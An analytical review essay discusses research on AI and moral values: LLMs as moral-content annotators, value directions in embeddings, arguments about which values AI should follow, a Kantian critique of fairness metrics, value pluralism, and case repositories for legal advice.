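The probability of care is 0.0576 / (0.0576 + 0.0722), or 44%. Majority voting would have given a "no" and the inclusive rule a "yes". The "no" labels from B and C are only weak evidence against care because both often miss it.

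Skorski and Landowska then added each LLM as one more annotator. By their estimate, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick missed 19% of the moral content on average, while people missed 53%. The models reported moral content that wasn't there slightly more often than people did (16% compared with 10%). They typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators, but GPT-5 mini, which the researchers tried only on the news passages, ranked near the middle for three of the five foundations.

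These figures depend on the estimated truth, which is partly based on the LLM's own labels. The news passages have only about 1.3 human annotations each, so an LLM that labels all of them supplies much of the evidence used to judge it. In a separate check, an independent expert reviewed a selection of posts in which the models had found much more moral content than people had, and agreed with the models' labels in most cases. In one post, a user asks whether France's president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". No human annotator had marked any moral language in it, while Claude had marked care, fairness and authority.

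The method uses disagreement among annotators only to estimate how reliable each one is, and it assumes that each text has one correct label. If annotators from different cultures read a text differently, as the MP2 poster on offensive language suggests they would, the method will rate those with the less common reading as inaccurate. Skorski and Landowska could have adjusted for annotators' backgrounds, but they had that information only for the news passages. All the texts are in English, mostly from English-speaking countries.

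The result is still encouraging for the approach of Schmer-Galunder and colleagues. Benkler and colleagues had found that their specialised RVR models recognised values better than GPT-3.5, but newer general models are apparently good enough at a related task to serve as judges, or at least as a check on the specialised models.

### Value as a direction in an embedding

AI agents usually represent value as a single number for how desirable a state or action is. Rescuing a stranger and winning the lottery might both get an 8, so the number doesn't show that only the rescue is morally good. In *Value as Semantic Embedding*, Leshinskaya and Chakroff propose deriving values from an embedding instead, and they use one from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Any phrase has an embedding, so any phrase can get a value, even if nobody has rated it. The method should also be able to measure several kinds of value separately.

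They tested this with moral value (how right something is) and hedonic value (how pleasant it is for the person concerned). They could separate both from an unrelated control attribute, but not from each other. "Winning the lottery" got a high moral value and "losing my wallet" a low one, although neither is a moral achievement or failing.

A toy embedding with two numbers, rightness and pleasantness, shows how this can happen. A simple way to find a "moral direction" is to average the embeddings of some good acts and subtract the average for some bad acts. A phrase's moral score is then its inner product with that direction, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

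- The good acts average (3, 1) and the bad acts (−3, −1), so the moral direction is (6, 2).
- Winning the lottery is (0, 4) and scores 0 × 6 + 4 × 2 = 8.
- Losing a wallet is (0, −3) and scores 0 × 6 − 3 × 2 = −6.

In this example, the embedding keeps rightness and pleasantness completely separate, but the scores mix them because the good acts in the sample were also more pleasant. With samples matched for pleasantness, the direction would be (6, 0), and both events would score 0. Entangled scores can therefore come from the model or from the researchers' choice of examples.

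Leshinskaya and Chakroff conclude that this problem must be solved before LLMs can make reasonable moral judgments. That seems too strong, because a score calculated from an embedding is not a judgment by the model. A chat model could easily explain that winning the lottery is not a moral achievement, whatever its embedding looks like. Their other conclusion, that embeddings contain usable information about value, has independent support. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) took the direction along which embeddings from another OpenAI model varied most. Using only this direction, with no further training, they got 73.9% of comparisons right on a test of human wellbeing.

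Leshinskaya has since addressed both problems with new co-authors in *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026). The paper uses sentences written so that moral value varies independently of grammar or of price. One set describes 17 acts, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, each with four levels of grammatical error. Morality and grammaticality were almost uncorrelated in people's ratings of these sentences (0.05), but the correlation was 0.46 in the ratings of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of an error-free sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.8.

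Several other open models made the same mistake, but the closed ones did not. The models rated morality accurately, but moral content distorted their judgments of grammar. In the 2023 embedding, the distortion had affected the measurements of moral value. The new study doesn't cover hedonic value, so the lottery result still hasn't been directly retested.

The second set mentions an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on the nurse's wrist during the kidney donation. Some closed models were affected here as well. GPT-5.4 nano's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.61 with the object's price and at 0.46 with the act's morality. This evidence is weaker, because the models had to rate the whole sentence and a life-saving kidney donation arguably does have great economic value. Cho and colleagues used shop prices as the standard and didn't ask people to make the same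 ratings, so it is unclear how people would have understood the task.

To test whether a direction affects behaviour, the researchers intervened on three open models as they answered, reversing the part of the models' internal activity that lay along the moral direction. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ratings on a separate set of moral scenarios fell from 0.92 to 0.68, as expected if the direction affects behaviour. Ratings of grammar improved, and the correlation between economic ratings and price rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, apparently because moral information had been interfering with these judgments.

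The effects varied by network layer, and 0.55 is the best result from any layer. Removing the moral direction without reversing it had no reliable effect in the preliminary checks. Such interventions can also have side effects. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that moving a word along one direction also shifts it along others, in proportion to how closely the directions align.

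Cho and colleagues found the same overlap in versions of the models trained only to predict text, so RLHF can't be its only source. They suspect the overlap comes from the way people use the word "good" for deeds, meals and sentences alike.

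## Arguments and proposals about which values AI should follow

Several MP2 papers address which values a model ought to have, either through philosophical arguments or by proposing ways to choose and state values. Measuring whose values a model's output resembles cannot answer this question.

### Values from the conditions of human existence

Developers often train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Hou and Green object that these words leave too much open, since a model can be helpful for almost any purpose. They want to define them through five deeper values: survival, sustainable intergenerational existence (raising a next generation and leaving it a liveable environment), society, education and truth. A harmless model would be one that threatens none of the five. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

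1. Values exist only if someone can value things, and humans are the only organisms known to make moral evaluations.
2. Humanity would die out if it sought the opposite of any of the five. People who sought falsehood, for example, would soon drink poison.
3. To value extinction is to value the end of all valuing, which is a contradiction.
4. The five are therefore foundational moral values, and developers should align AI with them.

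The third premise is doubtful. A chess club can vote to dissolve itself without contradiction, even though nobody can vote in the club afterwards. Similarly, someone who thinks human life contains too much suffering could consistently want humanity to end. Most people would find that view appalling, but their objection would be moral rather than logical. Someone can also be indifferent to education without seeking ignorance, and the argument rules out only the latter.

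More generally, something humans need in order to exist, such as oxygen, is not automatically a moral value. This is the problem of deriving an "ought" from facts, usually traced to David Hume. The best reply draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Hou and Green cite. He took it as a basic imperative that humanity must exist. If he is right, there is a moral reason to protect whatever humanity needs. But his imperative is itself a moral premise, so the five values no longer follow from logic and biology alone. This may not matter much in practice, since few people who disagree about AI's values want humanity to die out.

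A bigger problem is that the argument supports much weaker values than those Hou and Green apply to AI. They acknowledge that people in the past survived with little theoretical knowledge because they had enough practical knowledge. Survival therefore requires only some true beliefs, whereas their agenda for AI requires a model's outputs to conform to the facts. Survival doesn't require a just society either, since societies with slavery lasted for centuries. Hou and Green say that the five values, "construed more maximally", are also the foundation of human flourishing, but that reading needs its own argument.

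The values can also conflict, as when closing schools in an epidemic may save lives but reduce education. Hou and Green hold that survival comes before flourishing, which seems to favour closing the schools. But most epidemics would not end the human species, and neither would a month without school. The argument shows at most that humanity cannot do without any of the five values entirely, while most real decisions involve giving up a little of one value to gain a little of another.

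Hou and Green answer that foundational values need to be specified, first as mid-level principles and then as rules for particular situations, and that organisations should develop careful procedures for this. That is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest choices to the procedures. They also leave open whether AI can be aligned globally when people interpret the five values in conflicting ways.

The paper sorts the published principles of five technology companies under these values as evidence that the values are widely shared. None of the companies' principles fall under education, and some other placements are a stretch, such as OpenAI's "technical leadership" under truth and IBM's "robustness" under survival.

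### A Kantian criticism of fairness metrics

Mougan and Brand (2023) start from the individual in *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment*, whereas Hou and Green's values apply to groups of people, up to humanity as a whole. The paper relies on Immanuel Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. It applies this principle to fairness metrics, which measure whether a system treats people fairly, often by comparing groups such as men and women.

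This is not confirmed as an MP2 paper. Mougan commented on Rini's *Invited Talk #5* (2023), and the organisers offered commentator slots to people with accepted papers, but Mougan's accepted paper may have been a different one. Similarly, Gracie Reinecke commented on Saxe's lecture, but no MP2 paper by Reinecke is confirmed.

An invented example illustrates the two kinds of metric that Mougan and Brand contrast. In each of two groups, 100 people apply for a loan. Of these applicants, 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay it.

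- Bank 1 predicts perfectly and approves those 60 and 30 people. This satisfies *equal opportunity*, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups (here 100%). The overall approval rates differ, at 60% and 30%.
- Bank 2 approves 45 people in each group, starting with those who would repay. This satisfies *demographic parity*, which requires equal approval rates. But only 75% of the people in A who would repay get a loan, compared with 100% in B, and 15 borrowers in B default.

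Mougan and Brand argue that fairness metrics like equal opportunity are utilitarian, because they depend on the model's errors and therefore on the consequences of its decisions. By their count, this is true of 12 of the 14 group metrics in a survey by Wachter and colleagues. Kantians reject utilitarianism partly because it adds up benefits across people, so a large enough gain for one person can justify a loss for another. Mougan and Brand conclude that the field should pay more attention to metrics that examine the decisions themselves, such as demographic parity.

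The weak point is the claim that error-based metrics are utilitarian. A utilitarian would add up the benefits and harms to everyone affected by the loans, and would care how the errors were divided between A and B only if the division changed the total. Equal opportunity concerns only that division and can require a bank to accept a lower total benefit, so it is better described as a rule about how to distribute outcomes.

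Demographic parity is also an odd choice for a Kantian. Bank 2 refuses 15 people in group A who would have repaid, just to make the approval rates match, which looks a lot like using them as a means. A bank that approved applicants at random would also satisfy the metric. Mougan and Brand recognize part of the problem, since they say evaluation should go beyond meeting a "decision quota" and ask how each attribute contributes to the decision.

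*Beyond Demographic Parity* (poster 09 at MP2) argues that equal treatment differs from equal outcomes, and that demographic parity measures only equal outcomes. It proposes a test of equal treatment based on Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features that led to it, for example +10 points for income and −4 for postcode. A second program then tries to predict each applicant's group from these values. If it does no better than chance, the original model counts as treating the groups equally. A lender that refused one group mostly for low income and the other mostly for their postcodes would fail the test, even if it approved both groups equally often.

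Mougan and Brand's practical argument is stronger than their classification. A bank can always examine its own decisions, but it can't properly calculate equal opportunity because it doesn't normally find out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

One of Mougan and Brand's cases is the algorithm that the exam regulator Ofqual used in 2020, after the pandemic stopped A-level exams in the UK. It relied partly on each school's past results, so an outstanding student at a weak school could get a lower grade because of how earlier students had done. Mougan and Brand object that this fails to treat students as individuals. The objection is persuasive here, but any statistical prediction judges a person partly by what happened with similar people, so the objection, taken strictly, would also rule out credit scores. They ask whether AI should grade students at all, but for loans they ask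 only for a more complete evaluation of each applicant.

There is a wider dispute about whether Kantian duties suit machines. Della Foresta (2020) defends consequentialism as the most plausible basis for machine ethics and discusses moral conflict as a problem for the duty-based alternative. Another worry is that Kant wrote about moral agents, which AI systems may not be. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, replies that AI systems can be aligned within a Kantian framework without being moral agents.

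### Do models already have the concept of morality?

These proposals assume that someone has to put values into a model. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue that in one sense the values are already there. They begin with a theory of meaning in which one experience is a sign of another if it picks it out, as a loud noise signifies danger to an animal. A concept is a network of such links. The concept of fairness, for example, consists of everything that fairness signifies, such as impartiality, and everything that signifies fairness. Nothing in this theory requires consciousness or intentions, so it can apply to a program. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

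1. An LLM has concepts in this sense. Training adjusts its internal links until a passage of text (the sign) leads to the right next word (the object).
2. Values are products of society. Each has a long history of conflicting uses, and the totality of text is a very good record of them.
3. An LLM trained on enough of that text reproduces the network, including its conflicts.
4. So even a model without alignment training grasps morality "in concept".

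Pock and colleagues also conclude that if a model already contains many moral systems before alignment training, methods such as RLHF remove them and leave the particular values of the people doing the aligning.

They therefore distinguish two kinds of pluralism. Pluralism in content gives a model several values, each with one fixed meaning. Pluralism in concept treats each value as containing conflicting meanings. Suppose two people earned $400 together. One worked 30 hours, and the other, who has a sick child, worked 10. A fair division could be $200 each, $300 and $100 according to hours, or more for the parent according to need. If a developer defines fairness as pay in proportion to work, and gives honesty and kindness one definition each, the model has pluralism in content. A model with pluralism in concept would represent all three ideas of fairness and the history of argument over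 them.

Pock and colleagues see RLHF as an example of the first kind and think Constitutional AI comes closer to the second. In Constitutional AI, developers write principles and the model uses them to criticise and improve its own answers, so it relies on its existing understanding of those principles.

The obvious objection is that understanding a value is different from acting on it. A con artist, for example, has to understand honesty very well. Pock and colleagues imagine a model that answers that there is nothing wrong with "helping a friend spread fake news", and suggest that the answer might reveal a moral outlook that exists in society rather than being a mistake. That is possible, since some people do put loyalty first, but evidence that such people exist isn't enough for a user who wants to know whether to help the friend.

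Alignment may also erase less than they fear. In their appendix, ChatGPT, which had been through alignment training, gives what they consider a valid summary of Friedrich Nietzsche's account of where fairness came from. They reply that the loss may occur at a deeper level, in the statistical structure that represents the history of a value, but they don't propose a way to measure it.

The third premise is partly an empirical claim, and Pock and colleagues qualify it themselves. They accept that the absence of cultures with strong oral traditions from much of the training text is a reason for alignment. Rane and colleagues, who want concepts aligned before values, would add that developers can't assume a model's concepts match people's. An instruction not to harm animals would not protect fish if a system's concept of an animal left them out. The later finding that some open models confuse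 moral value with good grammar, even before alignment training, suggests the concern is real.

Pock and colleagues accept that practical uses require some alignment, and they ask developers to say openly which values they are imposing and to argue for them. That request is reasonable whether or not the paper's theory of meaning is correct.

### Value pluralism as an aim for AI

One argument for making AI pluralistic is that the same model serves people with incompatible moral views, and a model that holds one view may press it on all of them. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites critics who fear that current alignment methods homogenise diverse viewpoints in this way. A second argument applies only if value pluralism is true, in which case a model that always presents a moral conflict as having one right answer would be wrong about morality.

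The third argument is that today's values may need to change. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A system built in 1750 to follow the prevailing values of a slave-owning society might have prevented a legitimate change by confidently defending slavery. A pluralistic system would at least have presented the abolitionists' arguments too.

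A difficulty for pluralism is that some moral views deserve no influence over an AI system, so pluralists need a rule for excluding them. They can answer that they consider several values legitimate, not all. This is a good answer to the charge that pluralism accepts any value, but it means that a pluralistic system is not neutral, because its developers still have to decide where the limits are and defend those limits.

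Another objection is that an AI system often has to act. A chatbot can explain three ways of dividing $400, but a program that allocates kidneys must give each kidney to somebody. In such cases pluralism has to be combined with a procedure for making decisions. *New paper on aligning AI with human values* divides alignment into eliciting values from people, reconciling them into a target for training, and training the model. Its method for the first two steps, Moral Graph Elicitation, has a language model interview people about their values. The reconciling step has to deal with disagreement, and people who lose out there need a reason to accept the result.

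Adapting to each user instead would avoid the need for a common target, at least in private conversations, but it could leave people with the values they already have. Ammann's distinction shows why this is a drawback, although it is hard to apply. A person might stop eating meat after watching an accurate film about a slaughterhouse, or after an app has spent months showing them whatever made them feel guiltiest. Only the first change seems legitimate, presumably because that person had accurate information and was free to reject the conclusion. But truth and freedom of thought are themselves values, so even a system designed to leave people's values open needs some fairly firm values of its own.

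### Principles and cases

Once people have chosen values for an AI system, they have to state them in a form it can use. Feng and colleagues point out that law, medicine and business teach with cases as well as general rules. They propose building a repository of questions that users might ask an AI, with judgments about which kinds of response are appropriate. They tried parts of the process on legal advice.

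1. **Collect real questions.** The researchers gathered 33 "seed" cases, many of them from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a free mobile game with millions of users across the United States sells user data, runs ads and asks what the company's legal strategy should be.
2. **Ask experts what matters.** Twenty legal experts discussed the cases in six online workshops. They considered five types of response: a content warning, a refusal, general advice, specific advice that cites relevant laws, and a follow-up question. For the game company, they wanted to know such things as where it operates, whether children play and whether the advertisers also collect data.
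3. **Generate variations.** GPT-4 rewrites the case along one of these dimensions. For the advertisers it produced three versions. In the first they collect no data, in the second they collect it but keep it to themselves, and in the third they share it with the company.
4. **Ask the public.** Crowd workers rate each type of response from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also correct the generated cases.

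*Case Repositories* gives no ratings for the game company, so this example of the last stage is hypothetical. If the workers preferred a follow-up question about the players' ages, and the owner of a quiz app later asked for similar advice, the AI would find the game company's case and ask about ages too.

A case specifies how a model should respond in a particular situation, which a principle can leave open. "Give helpful legal advice and avoid harm", for example, doesn't determine whether a model should name a child-privacy law, ask a question or refuse. People can also agree about a case while disagreeing about the reason, so a community doesn't have to agree on a moral theory first.

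The main difficulty is deciding which precedent applies. The quiz app differs from the game in many ways, and the system has to treat the players' ages as important and the colour of the logo as irrelevant. That judgment requires something very like a principle. Here the experts' dimensions provide it, so the repository already contains general rules in a weak form. This is a smaller problem than it seems, because Feng and colleagues offer cases as a complement to written principles. They want the two to correct each other, as in reflective equilibrium. Principles help to find the relevant cases, and a case that everyone judges differently from a principle is a reason to revise that principle.

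The fourth step is more worrying because experts choose the dimensions but members of the public rate the responses, and the public may well find a confident answer appropriate even when it gets the law wrong. Asking experts to rate the legal content and the public to rate things like tone and paternalism would reduce this problem. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that critics have long seen reasoning from cases, or casuistry, as open to manipulation, and that case law is mainly a Western practice. They had not yet tested whether a model with access to the repository gives better answers, though they had begun to extend the work to medicine and mental health.
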